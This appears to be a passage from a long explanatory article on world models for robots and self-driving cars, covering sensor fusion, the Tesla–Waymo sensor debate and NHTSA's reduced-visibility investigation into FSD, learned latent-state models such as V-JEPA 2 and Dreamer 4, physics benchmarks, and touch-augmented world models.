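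The grid can also represent an object without labelling it. An overturned trailer fills its cubes even if the detector was never trained on one. But the grid is large, with 640,000 half-metre cubes for the same area up to a height of 8 metres, and halving the cubes' width multiplies the number by eight. A full cube also doesn't show whether it is part of a child or a postbox, or where that object will be in a second, unless the designers add that information.

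Neither grid stores relations explicitly. Indoor robots sometimes use a 3D scene graph instead, in which each node is a room, object or person and each link is a relation such as "on" or "inside". If the graph has a mug on a tray and someone carries off the tray, the robot can infer that the mug went too. A planner can also search the graph for "the mug in the kitchen" without checking every cube. But someone has to choose which relations to include, and an early mistake in identifying an object will carry over into every link attached to it.

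### Driving without a readable world state

An end-to-end driving model is a single network, trained on recorded driving, that turns sensor data into a path or steering commands. Any world state is latent, spread over numbers with no assigned meaning. Designers don't have to decide in advance which details matter. For example, the model can learn to use the fact that a pedestrian is looking at her phone, which a box labelled "pedestrian" leaves out, if it helps predict what good drivers do. The whole network is also trained for driving, so it doesn't use capacity to measure parked cars more precisely than the task requires.

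A drawback of end-to-end models is that engineers can't check the intermediate steps. They can use a tracker's log to find out when and why it lost a cyclist, but if an end-to-end model drives into one, they may be unable to tell whether it failed to detect him, lost track of him after he went behind a van, or predicted his path wrongly. Many designers compromise by training the network as a whole but adding outputs for objects or occupancy. These outputs help with debugging, although the part of the network that steers doesn't have to rely on them.

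Waymo has tried the approach in a research model called EMMA. *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) reports that the company saw potential in EMMA as a general driving model and found that it helped with tasks such as object detection. But EMMA was hard to use on its own because it needed a lot of computation, used neither lidar nor radar, and could take in only a few image frames, a limit the Atari agents also had.

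### Do more sensors help?

Researchers can compare designs on nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 twenty-second drives in Boston and Singapore. Its main score, out of 100, combines how many objects a system finds with how accurately it estimates their position, size, heading and speed. In 2022 the camera-only system BEVFormer scored 56.9, and BEVFusion, which combines cameras and lidar in a bird's-eye-view grid, scored 72.9. By the end of 2023 a camera-only version of Sparse4D had reached 71.9, although it used frames recorded after the moment it was analysing, which a car on the road wouldn't have. Better networks can evidently compensate for much of the lack of lidar, at least on these recordings, most of which come from dry days. Systems that combine sensors also kept improving over the same period.

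Fusion can also make a system fragile if its designers never prepared it to lose a sensor. MetaBEV, a 2023 system built for that situation, still scored 69.2 on nuScenes with its cameras off. With the lidar off, it beat BEVFusion by 35.5 points. Both systems had the same cameras, so the difference came from how each network combined its inputs and from its training.

Evidence from the road is more anecdotal. Mathews describes videos that Srikanth Thirumalai, a vice president at Waymo, showed at a conference in 2025. In them, lidar detected people the cameras had missed who were about to step into the road, including a woman coming around a stopped bus. The cars stopped or steered clear. The videos are good examples of one sensor detecting what another misses, but Waymo selected them, and they don't show how often this happens.

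### Tesla against Waymo

Tesla started moving its cars from cameras and radar to cameras alone in 2021. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has defended the decision by arguing that extra sensors make driving more dangerous. In an August 2025 post, he asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" and called this problem sensor contention. Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025) reproduces the post.

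When well-calibrated sensors disagree about the same object because of ordinary noise, fusion averages their readings, giving more weight to the more accurate sensor. Suppose the camera measures the distance to the vehicle ahead as 60 metres, with a typical error of 6 metres, and the radar measures it as 50 metres, with a typical error of 1 metre. The weighted average is 50.3 metres, which is more accurate than either reading alone.

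Musk's objection is stronger when the readings come from different objects. If the radar echo came from a sign above the road, the average describes nothing real, and a car that relies on it may brake for no reason. Older car radars were prone to this confusion because they measured height poorly. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Musk's complaint at the time that radar had begun to add more noise than signal. That is an argument against poor radar or poor matching. He seems to have accepted this in a 2021 private message that Electrek's editor later published, in which he wrote that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". He added that no such radar existed. Waymo now fits six imaging radars to each car.

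He also pointed out that lidar performs badly in snow, rain and dust because the particles scatter its light, but that is as much a reason to add radar as to drop lidar. He claimed that sensor contention was why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways, but Waymo was already testing driverless cars on freeways with employees on board. By February 2026, it was reporting service on a growing network of freeways.

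His best-known argument is that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and a neural network should be enough. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov partly agrees. In remarks quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026), he called cameras alone a reasonable choice for a driver-assistance product, or for roughly matching human performance. But he said that for a driverless car meant to be much safer than a person, weak sensing produces "a safety curve that flattens out way too early". CleanTechnica gives no data for that curve. Dolgov also sees lidar and radar as more than backups. In Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*, he argues that the combined view is far better than any one sensor's, and that protection against a leaf on the lens is an additional benefit.

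So the two companies are partly arguing about different products. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, has a driver who is supposed to take over when the cameras don't provide enough information. This only works if the system can detect the problem and warn the driver in time.

### The reduced-visibility investigation

Since October 2024, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating whether FSD can do this. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. Electrek (2026) describes such an analysis as the last stage before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall.

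NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, by the time of the upgrade, the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect that its cameras were impaired, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an update to the detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

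In terms of the seven requirements, this is a failure to handle uncertainty as well as a failure of sensing, and adding radar would not necessarily fix it. Suppose a car is driving into low sun, with even odds that there is a vehicle ahead. A radar echo favours a vehicle by 10 to 1. The camera, blinded by glare, shows nothing, which would count 20 to 1 against a vehicle if it were working properly. A system that still gives full weight to the camera puts the probability of a vehicle at 0.33, while one that detects the glare and ignores the camera puts it at 0.91. Fusion helps here only if the system can tell which sensors to discount, and a car with only cameras has no other sensors to use once it discounts them.

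The detection system also has to avoid false alarms. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, the agency asks what Tesla changed to reduce false detections and needless braking, and how many more detections were missed as a result. It also asks why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA ended a separate investigation into needless braking, also on 2 July, citing low demonstrated hazard.

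The letter drew attention mainly for the title of an internal Tesla document, "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had already handed it over, and NHTSA wanted the emails, test records and safety assessments behind it. The agency considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone, but the letter doesn't disclose the document's contents. Tesla's reply was due on 12 August. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the case as an engineering analysis.

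Even a recall would not show whether cameras are enough. NHTSA (2026) states that its investigation focuses on whether the system detects the loss of visibility and alerts the driver early enough. Tesla could conceivably fix that with better software and no new sensors. Nine crashes are also not enough to calculate a crash rate, because the public doesn't know how many miles FSD has driven in fog or glare, and NHTSA suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting.

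Tesla's own figures look much better. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports that cars with FSD engaged travelled 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions, 2.4 to 2.7 times the roughly 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. But the FSD cars also had drivers supervising them, and drivers choose when to switch FSD on. Both groups of cars have the same cameras, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of leaving out radar.

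Comparing Tesla with Waymo doesn't isolate the effect of sensors either, because the companies also differ in their software, maps, routes and use of human supervision. Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver by February 2026, but Thirumalai told Mathews that no one could make a valid statistical comparison with another company's system because comparable safety metrics were lacking. General Motors' Cruise also had lidar and radar, and it shut down its robotaxis after a serious accident.

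Comparing Teslas with and without radar, on the same roads and in the same weather, would be most informative. Tesla is well placed to do this because it sold many cars with radar and later turned the radar off. In its letter, NHTSA asks for tests from before and after the change, and for the distance at which the sensors detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. But Tesla can ask for its answers to be kept confidential, and the public crash records already have large gaps. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports that these crashes appeared in federal filings in November, with redactions that limit what anyone outside the agency can learn about the cause.

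## How do learned world models predict what happens next?

A learned world model gets its prediction rule from recordings. It also learns what to put in the state, as an end-to-end driving model does. A tracker in a car predicts a cyclist's position from a rule an engineer wrote, but nobody has written a usable rule for how a dishcloth folds or what happens to a full cup when a gripper bumps it.

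### Learning a state and a rule

Training uses recordings of what a camera saw and, ideally, of what the machine did between one frame and the next. An encoder network $E$ turns each observation $z_t$ into a latent state $h_t$, the list of numbers that stands for the scene. A predictor network $P$ takes that list and the action $u_t$, and outputs a guess at the next latent state. The encoder then processes the frame that actually came next, which gives an error:

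$$h_t=E(z_t),\qquad \hat h_{t+1}=P(h_t,u_t),\qquad \text{error}=\lVert \hat h_{t+1}-E(z_{t+1})\rVert$$

After each comparison, the training procedure adjusts the networks slightly, in whatever direction would have made the error smaller.

Suppose a gripper is 30 cm from a mug, and the latent state is a single number that happens to equal that distance. The arm moves 10 cm towards the mug. An untrained predictor might subtract only half of the movement and predict 25. The next frame encodes to 20, so the error is 5, and training raises the fraction, perhaps to 0.7, which would give 23 on the same clip. After enough clips the fraction settles near 1, and the network has learned a rule of motion that nobody wrote down. Real latent states are much longer. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a video model from Meta that uses about 360,000 numbers for a single frame.

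The predictor has the same role as the transition model in the Bayes filter, but predictors of this kind output a single prediction without probabilities. If a child might come out on either side of a van, a single prediction cannot represent both possibilities.

The encoder and predictor can also get a perfect score without learning anything. If the encoder outputs 7 for every frame, the predictor can always output 7 and never be wrong. Researchers call this collapse. One remedy is to add a third network that has to rebuild each frame from its latent state, which it can't do if every frame has the same one. Another is to keep the latent states different from one another by other means, without rebuilding the frames. Much of the disagreement in this field is about which remedy to choose.

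David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber were already training machines inside such a model in 2018. A Genie researcher interviewed in Google's *Ask a Techspert* credits their paper with popularising the term "world model". Their system compressed each frame of a video game into a few dozen numbers and learned how those numbers changed with the player's moves. In one game, where monsters throw fireballs, they trained a player entirely inside the model, and it then did well in the real game. But some players learned to move in ways that stopped the model's monsters from ever firing, which did not work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber reduced this problem by making the model's predictions more random, so its faults were harder to exploit.

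### Choosing an action

A trained model can predict the results of actions that the machine has not taken, so a planner can try them out there first. Assran and colleagues gave a robot arm its goal as a photograph, for example of the gripper closed around a cup. The planner looks for the action whose predicted result is closest to the encoded photograph:

$$u^*=\arg\min_{u}\;\lVert P(h_t,u)-E(z_{\text{goal}})\rVert$$

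The search starts with 800 random movements, each described by seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. It keeps the movements with the best predicted results, draws 800 more that are similar to them, and does this for ten rounds. The arm then carries out the best movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again.

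The planner can work with a mediocre model because it searches again after every movement. In one test the correct movement was 10 cm, and the model's predictions favoured one of about 5 cm in the same direction. The arm would stop short, but the next picture would show that, and the next search would make up some of the difference. Searching again doesn't help with mistakes that the arm can't undo, such as pushing the cup off the table.

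The other method is to train a policy inside the model beforehand. A policy is a network that goes straight from a state to an action, and it learns by trial and error in imagined episodes which actions lead to good results. Training takes a lot of computing, but the machine doesn't have to search when it acts.

### The V-JEPA line

JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022 while at Meta. V-JEPA 2 trained in two stages, the first on more than a million hours of internet video with no record of anyone's actions. In that stage, the network had to predict the latent states of hidden patches in each clip, not their colours. To prevent collapse, the correct answers came from a slowly changing copy of the encoder, which training could not adjust to make the answers easier to predict.

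The second stage produced V-JEPA 2-AC (action-conditioned). Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of robot-arm video, along with the arm's movements. The clips included failures, and nobody had labelled them as such.

They then tested the model with one ordinary camera on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. The arms picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and a box in 65%. With Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements, the rates were 15% and 10%. When the task was only to grasp the object, V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded with the cup in 65% of trials and with the box in 25%. Surprisingly, the longer task went better with the box. The photographs provided for each stage of the pick-and-place trials may have helped, but with only ten trials per laboratory, the difference could also be luck.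 The researchers also moved the camera by hand until they found a position that worked, because the model has to infer from the picture which way "left" is for the arm.

Each action took 16 seconds to plan. A pick-and-place run allowed up to 18 actions, or nearly five minutes of computing, and the mug needed to stay in place while the system planned.

The model is also weak at keeping track of objects that are out of view. In the planning formula, every prediction starts from the encoding of the latest frame and the position of the arm. If a box hides the mug in that frame, no information about the mug is kept from earlier frames, so the latent state is closer to a compressed observation than to a belief about the scene.

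In *V-JEPA 2.1*, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) found another weakness in V-JEPA 2, whose latent states contained little usable information about depth and scene layout. They traced this to the training error, which covered only the hidden patches and so did not push the network to record what was in the visible ones. Including the visible patches improved depth and layout but made the model worse at recognising actions. Applying the error at intermediate layers as well reversed most of that decline. With a larger network and 142 million more images, the finished model had less than half its predecessor's error in estimating depth.

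On the robot arm, V-JEPA 2.1 grasped a cup in seven of ten trials, compared with six for V-JEPA 2 with the same planning time. It succeeded in eight when it planned eight steps ahead, but each plan then took 14 seconds instead of 3. The 20% improvement that the paper reports is therefore a difference of two trials. The more interesting result is that longer plans helped V-JEPA 2.1, because they had made V-JEPA 2 worse. Most of the remaining failures happened because the gripper closed too early or loosened its hold on the way.

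Long plans are hard because errors accumulate with each predicted step, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. If a robot had only ten movements to choose from, eight steps would give 100 million sequences. V-JEPA 2-AC avoided the problem in pick-and-place by having people supply photographs of the intermediate goals. H-JEPA, a follow-up from October 2026, is designed to work without them. *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026) describes H-JEPA as a stack of several predictors, with the higher ones predicting further ahead. The top level plans towards the goal, and its predictions become the intermediate goals for the level below.

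*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) instead trains the latent state, the predictor and a policy together. It prevents collapse by forcing the latent states into an even, bell-shaped spread. The policy can act by itself, or it can suggest actions for the planner to check so that the planner wastes fewer tries. LeWAM succeeded on 89.7% of tasks with a lot of contact between objects, compared with 28.6% for earlier JEPAs, and on 46.2% of long tasks, compared with 10.9%. Its planning was also 32 times faster.

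### Dreamer 4

Dreamer 4 also predicts latent states, but it learns them by reconstructing images. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained it on 2,541 hours of people playing the video game Minecraft, with every mouse movement and key press recorded (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025). The encoder learned to compress each frame so that a decoder could redraw it, even with some patches missing.

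The predictor is a diffusion model. During training, it learns to recover a clean latent state from one mixed with random noise, given the earlier states and the player's actions. To predict the next frame, it starts with pure noise and removes it in steps. Different starting noise can lead to a different future, so several samples give some idea of the range of possible futures.

Diffusion models are normally slow. The first version of this one needed 64 steps per frame and ran at 0.8 frames a second. Simply cutting the steps to four made the pictures much worse, so Hafner and colleagues trained the network to take larger steps, each matching the result of two smaller ones. This training and a more efficient architecture raised the speed to 21 frames a second on a single H100 chip, slightly faster than the game itself runs.

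In a test of Dreamer 4, a person played a version of Minecraft that the model generated on screen. The player could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as digging a pit, riding a boat, and looking away from an object and back again, compared with five in Oasis, the best of the older Minecraft models. When the player had placed a few blocks of a wall, Oasis would fill in large structures that nobody had built. It had learned what a Minecraft building site usually turns into, which is different from learning what a given key press does.

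A policy then practiced in imagined episodes, without any contact with the real game, before it had to find diamonds in real Minecraft worlds. An experienced person needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to do this. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in only 0.7% of its hour-long games, but this is a hard test of the model, and the policy reached earlier milestones far more often. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of games, compared with 11% for an agent trained by imitation and built on Gemma 3, Google's general-purpose vision and language model.

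The model's memory is 9.6 seconds long, six times as long as in earlier Minecraft models. However, a monster that stays out of view for ten seconds no longer influences the prediction, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change by themselves.

### Generating whole scenes

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 turns a written description into a scene that the user can move through. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report in *Genie 3* that it runs at 24 frames a second and keeps a scene consistent for a few minutes. The system keeps no 3D model of the scene. It generates each frame from up to a minute of what came before, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*.

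Genie 3 gives users limited control over the scene. Hafner and colleagues could not test it on their Minecraft tasks because it accepts only camera movements and one general "interact" button. Google opened a prototype to paying subscribers in the United States in January 2026 (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, *Project Genie*, 2026). Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google DeepMind Launches Project Genie Prototype To Create Model Worlds* reports that this version stopped after 60 seconds, sometimes responded late to the controls, and lacked a feature that lets users change the world by typing an event. heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs* reports that Google has since added real places from Street View and that the team is mainly interested in robotics and in simulating disasters.

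World Labs' newest model, Atlas, stores each input image with the location and angle of the camera that took it (*Atlas*, 2026). It generates views from new positions by diffusion, using all the stored images. A doorway can therefore look the same when the camera returns to it, however long the detour, provided an image of it is still stored. Atlas can also output depth maps and 3D scenes.

Atlas fills in whatever the images don't show. In one demonstration it produced an aerial view from a single ground-level photograph of a garden. The garden was right, but the model had made up the buildings around it. Adding a second photograph corrected the cottage, and adding a third corrected the main house. Invented buildings are fine for a filmmaker, but a robot would need to distinguish them from real ones.

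World Labs had outside raters compare how well Atlas and five other generators followed a given camera path, and between 75% and 94% of votes went to Atlas. But Atlas received the path as exact coordinates while the others received a description in words, so the test mainly shows the advantage of having coordinates as input. Moving the camera is also the easy part of acting in a scene, since it changes only the view. Atlas can help build robot simulations in which objects move and collide, though the company doesn't explain how much of the physics comes from Atlas.

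| | Training data | Training objective | What the user or planner controls | Speed | How long a scene holds together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Over 1 million hours of video, then under 62 hours with robot actions | Match the latent state of hidden patches, then of the next frame | Arm and gripper | 16 seconds to plan an action | Predictor trained on 4-second clips |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours of Minecraft | Redraw frames; remove noise from the next latent state | Mouse and keyboard | 21 frames a second | 9.6 seconds |
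| Genie 3 | Real video and games | Generate the next frame | Camera and one "interact" button | 24 frames a second | A few minutes |
| Atlas | A "large diverse corpus" of several kinds of data | Remove noise from the next image or depth map | Camera position and angle | Real-time version announced in November 2026 | Videos of up to a minute |

### Tests of intuitive physics

A scene can look coherent and still break the laws of physics. Psychologists test infants' knowledge of physics by showing them something impossible and timing how long they stare, and AI researchers have borrowed the method. In a typical pair of clips, a ball rolls behind a screen and the screen comes down, revealing the ball in one clip and empty space in the other. A world model passes if its prediction error is larger for the impossible clip, so random guessing passes half the time.

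The first V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, an early test of this type with simple scenes, while models that predicted pixels scored much closer to chance. In June 2025, Meta researchers released a harder version, IntPhys 2, which tests object permanence, continuity (things don't jump from place to place), solidity, and whether objects keep their shape and colour, in more complex computer-generated scenes. Most of the models they tried scored about 50%, while people were nearly perfect. V-JEPA's high score on the first test evidently depended on the scenes being simple. These results don't cover V-JEPA 2.1, Genie 3 or Atlas, which came later.

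Physics-IQ, also from 2025, tests video generators on real events such as a ball hitting a row of dominoes. The researchers filmed 66 events twice each, from three angles. A model sees up to the first three seconds and has to generate the next five, and the score depends on whether things move in the right place, at the right time and by the right amount. Real events vary between takes, so a score of 100 means that the generated video is as close to the real one as the second take was to the first; there is no human baseline. The best of the original models scored just under 30. OpenAI's Sora scored 10, although its videos were the hardest to tell from real footage, which shows that a video can look real without moving correctly. Within a few months another generator, Magi-1, had reached about 56 by using all three seconds.

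Newer models come with their own tests. A university institute in Abu Dhabi released PAN 2 in November 2026. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) reports that the model did well on measures that include physical consistency and whether things persist, but gives no scores.

### Abstract states or pixels?

One reason to predict abstract states instead of pixels is that most of a picture doesn't matter. Assran and colleagues give the example of a field of grass, where a model that predicts pixels must place every blade, which is impossible to predict and which no robot needs. Pixel error also weights objects by their area. In a frame of 256 by 256 pixels, a distant child 8 pixels wide and 20 high takes up about 0.25% of the picture. Leaving her out adds very little to the model's error, while mistakes in the leaves behind her, which may cover half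 the frame, can add far more.

The most direct evidence is a comparison with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia. Assran and colleagues fine-tuned Cosmos on the same robot data and used it in the same kind of planner. Cosmos took four minutes per action and never picked up and placed the cup, which V-JEPA 2-AC did in eight of ten trials. Cosmos also evaluated only a tenth as many movements, taking about 300 milliseconds for each one, compared with 2 milliseconds for V-JEPA 2-AC. Cosmos had trained on 20 times as much video, so a lack of data doesn't explain the result. But Assran and colleagues developed V-JEPA 2-AC themselves, used an early version of Cosmos, and were, to their knowledge, the first to try controlling a robot with it. Dreamer 4, a later model trained on pictures, can run in real time.

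The argument for predicting pixels is that nobody knows in advance which details matter, and a model that has to produce the whole image has less freedom to discard them. An encoder that never has to reconstruct the scene may lose useful information without anyone noticing, as V-JEPA 2 did with depth. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that their planner can only be as good as the information in the latent state.

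Pictures are also easy to check. Anyone who watched Oasis fill in the wall could see what was wrong, whereas the same mistake in a latent state would be a change in thousands of unlabelled numbers. PAN 2 predicts an internal state and then reconstructs what a camera would see, so that people can compare the prediction with what happens.

Learning to generate video seems to teach a network something useful for acting. When Hafner and colleagues trained policies purely by imitation, the policy that started from Dreamer 4's world model beat the one that started from Gemma 3, even though Gemma 3 had trained on far more data.

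Anastasis Germanidis, co-chief executive of the video company Runway, argues in *Runway* that models should learn from video first and adapt to a particular robot afterwards, because robot data is limited but video is practically infinite. Runway was sponsoring the newsletter that published the essay. His argument is a good one for learning from video but not for predicting pixels, since V-JEPA 2 also learned from video before adapting to robots, without predicting pixels.

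The two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Dreamer 4 and Atlas both run diffusion on compressed latent states and turn the result into images only at the end. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, classes Dreamer 4 as a latent video diffusion model and notes that it is slower to sample from than earlier Dreamers. The camps still disagree about whether the latent state should have to contain enough information to redraw the scene. Settling this would require training two models of the same size on the same video and robot data, one with redrawing and one without, and running both on the same robot arm. The answer may well depend on the task, since threading a cable, for example, can depend on a detail one pixel wide.

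### The shortage of action data

Both approaches need to learn what actions do, and ordinary video shows little of this. A cooking video shows an egg cracking, but not how hard the cook pressed or which signals moved her fingers. To record actions, someone has to put sensors on a person or operate a robot by remote control, and the recording takes as long as the task. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) adds that somebody has to put the objects back after each attempt, recover from failures and maintain the hardware. Movements recorded on one robot may not suit a robot with a different hand.

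Wang Xiaogang, the chairman of the Chinese company ACE Robotics, estimates that world models could eventually need about 10 million hours of data on how people and objects move and interact, equivalent to 5,000 people working full time for a year. CNA's *How AI ‘world models’ are helping robots learn to adapt* reports that this is around 100 times what his company has. ACE is collecting more data in shops and factories by filming workers, who can also wear sensors that track their hands. Recordings of mistakes, such as someone dropping a jar, are useful too because the model can learn from them what failure looks like.

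The published experiments needed much less action data. Hafner and colleagues trained versions of Dreamer 4 on all 2,541 hours of video but included the players' actions for only some of it. With actions for 100 hours, the model got 85% of the benefit of having them all on one measure of picture accuracy and 100% on another. With 10 hours, it got 53% and 75%. The model could also apply what it had learned about the controls to worlds where it had been given only video. When the researchers withheld all actions from two of the game's three worlds, which have different landscapes and creatures, it still got 76% and 80% of the benefit there on the same two measures.

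In Minecraft, however, every player has the same body and keys, and each key always has the same effect. The 62 hours used to train V-JEPA 2-AC were enough, but only for one type of arm moving cups and boxes around a table. Wang's company wants robots for hotels and shops, where the objects, tasks and ways to fail vary far more. His figure is a businessman's estimate, and CNA doesn't report how he arrived at it, but the small experiments can't refute it.

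Simulation could make up part of the shortfall. Huawei generates traffic situations for its driving system that are too rare to collect on the road. World Labs reports that robots trained entirely in its simulations later worked for hours on physical hardware. But it builds each simulation from recordings of a real task, and it has to accurately reproduce properties that a camera can't measure directly, such as weight and friction.

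## What do touch and sound add to a learned world model?

A robot hand closes around a small cube, hiding it from the camera. The hand may be holding the cube, or the cube may have slipped onto the table behind the fingers. The camera image is the same in both cases, but the difference matters as soon as the hand lifts.

Touch can show whether a hand is holding a cube when a picture can't. Suppose a world model starts with a probability of 0.5 that the hand is holding the cube. The picture is equally likely either way, so a model that has only the picture stays at 0.5. Then the fingertips register firm pressure, which has a probability of 0.95 if the cube is in the hand and 0.02 if it isn't. A model that also has touch raises its probability to 0.98.

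### The Visuo-Tactile World Model

*Visuo-Tactile World Models* (Higuera, Arnaud et al., 2026) describes VT-WM, a model built for cases like this. An ordinary camera films the table, and the robot arm's four-fingered hand has a touch sensor in each fingertip. Each sensor films the inside of a soft surface as it deforms, so its output is also a kind of video.

Each sense has its own encoder. The image encoder, from Nvidia's Cosmos, compresses nine frames covering the last 1.5 seconds. The touch encoder compresses two frames from each fingertip, covering only the last 0.16 seconds, because contact changes quickly and depends on what is happening at the finger. Both encoders output tokens, each a list of numbers representing a small part of the input.

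The predictor is a transformer, a type of network in which tokens exchange information through a process called attention. Each token takes in information from other tokens, and gives more weight to those that seem relevant to it. In VT-WM, all the image and touch tokens from the same moment attend to one another, so a patch of the picture that shows closed fingers can pick up the firm pressure. Each token also attends to its own earlier versions, which lets the model register movement. The tokens then attend to the robot's action, meaning the movement of the wrist and whether the hand opens or closes. With $v_t$ for the image tokens, $\tau_t$ for the touch tokens and $u_t$ for the action, the whole step is:

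$$(\hat v_{t+1},\hat\tau_{t+1})=P(v_t,\tau_t,u_t)$$

To predict further ahead, the model takes these predictions as its next input, so it needs real touch readings only at the start and then works from its own predictions of what the fingers will feel.

The training data consisted of only 124 recordings of a person operating the robot by remote control, about 83 minutes across eight tasks. Higuera and colleagues trained a vision-only model on the same recordings for comparison. Both models received the same starting frames and the robot's actual movements, then predicted the rest of the video. A tracking program then followed points on the objects in the real and predicted videos.

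The score is the Fréchet distance between the two paths. If one person walked along the real path and another along the predicted one, each free to slow down but not to turn back, the Fréchet distance would be the length of the shortest rope that could connect them all the way. If a cube moves 300 pixels and the Fréchet distance is 60 pixels, the normalised error is 60/300, or 0.2.

For objects that really moved, touch reduced this error by 33% on average. Higuera and colleagues call this a gain in object permanence, but the score covers the object's whole path, including the parts the camera can see, so a model could improve its score just by predicting pushes more accurately. Stacking cubes is the closest to a real test of permanence, because the hand hides the cube while moving it. VT-WM kept the cube in its predictions and showed it in the right place when the hand opened, while the cube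 sometimes vanished from the vision-only model's predictions. The reduction in error was statistically significant for stacking cubes and for placing and pushing fruit, but not for wiping with a cloth or scribbling with a marker.

The other measure covers objects that should have stayed still because nothing was pushing them. In one recording, the hand makes a wiping motion just above a cloth without touching it. The vision-only model predicted that the cloth would be dragged along, while VT-WM predicted that it would mostly stay in place. Adding touch reduced this kind of error by 29% on average, but results ranged from a 66% reduction for the cloth task to a slight increase for the marker task.

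Higuera and colleagues then used both models to plan on the real robot. The planner worked much like the one for V-JEPA 2-AC, with a photograph as the goal. It tried 36 movement sequences in each of ten rounds, planning two seconds ahead. Touch wasn't part of the goal, so it could help only by improving the predictions.

Both models always reached the button, a task that takes no knowledge of contact. VT-WM had higher success rates on the other tasks, by 10% for pushing fruit, 35% for reaching an object and then pushing it, 31% for wiping and 11% for stacking. The vision-only plans often left the hand hovering just above the object, so the push or wipe that followed moved nothing. This convincingly explains why touch helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because each task had only five trials. A simple count of successes in five trials can change only in steps of 20 percentage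 points, so the reported figures presumably include partial credit.

Better prediction also doesn't guarantee better action. Across 12 tasks, *ContactWorld* (2026) varied how the model represented sight and touch while keeping the architecture, training and planner fixed. Touch generally slowed the build-up of errors in long predictions, but success rates didn't improve uniformly. The study included 900 physical trials, with two types of robot and three types of touch sensor.

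### A gate for touch

Touch sensors give useful information only some of the time. In the six real tasks that *VT-WAM* (2026) examined, the touch signal changed mainly around brief moments of contact. The rest of the time, small fluctuations in the sensor's readings carry no information about the scene, but a network trained on little data may learn to respond to them.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FeelWorld*, deal with this by adding a gate. Their model predicts whether the gripper is touching anything, how the sensor's surface is deforming, and whether the object is slipping. If the predicted probability of contact is at least 0.5, the gate $g$ is 1 and touch can influence the visual prediction. Otherwise it is 0:

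$$\hat v = v + g\cdot A(v,\tau)$$

Here $A$ is the information that the image tokens receive from the touch tokens. The touch tokens can always receive information from the image tokens, so the model can use the image to anticipate contact when it predicts touch. People appear to weight each sense by its reliability, and the gate is a crude version of this with only two settings.

Ma and colleagues tested the model on grasping potato chips, grasping fruit and inserting a USB plug. They measured how different the predicted and real images looked on a standard scale where lower is better. The vision-only model scored 0.084. Adding touch without a gate reduced the score to 0.071, training the model to predict contact and slip reduced it to 0.067, and the gate reduced it to 0.058.

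Timing mattered even more in planning. Ma and colleagues gave the planner a target touch reading as well as a target image, and penalized predicted slipping. When the planner pursued the touch goal from the start, it succeeded in 57.5% of trials, compared with 49.2% using vision alone. When it used touch only once the model predicted contact, it succeeded in 81.7%. A gripper that is still 10 cm from the plug gets no touch signal from it, so pursuing the touch goal that early only interferes with the approach.

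### Predicting touch and action together

FeelWorld and VT-WM predict the results of many possible movements, and a separate planner chooses between them. A world action model does both in one process, typically by generating the future video and the robot's next movements together, removing noise in steps as Dreamer 4 does. At each step, the predicted video and the movements can influence each other. Versions with touch also predict the touch signals from the robot's fingers.

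Most of these models start from a video generator already trained on huge amounts of ordinary video. Wu, You and colleagues (2026) found in *Tactile-WAM* that adding touch can make such a model worse. On nine simulated tasks, with 50 trials each, a model without touch succeeded 15.6% of the time, and one with unrestricted touch succeeded 15.1%. In another set of tasks, the model with unrestricted touch had 50% more error when predicting future frames, with visible blurring around the objects. Wu and colleagues call this "tactile pollution" and attribute it to a small amount of touch data disrupting what the network had learned from video.

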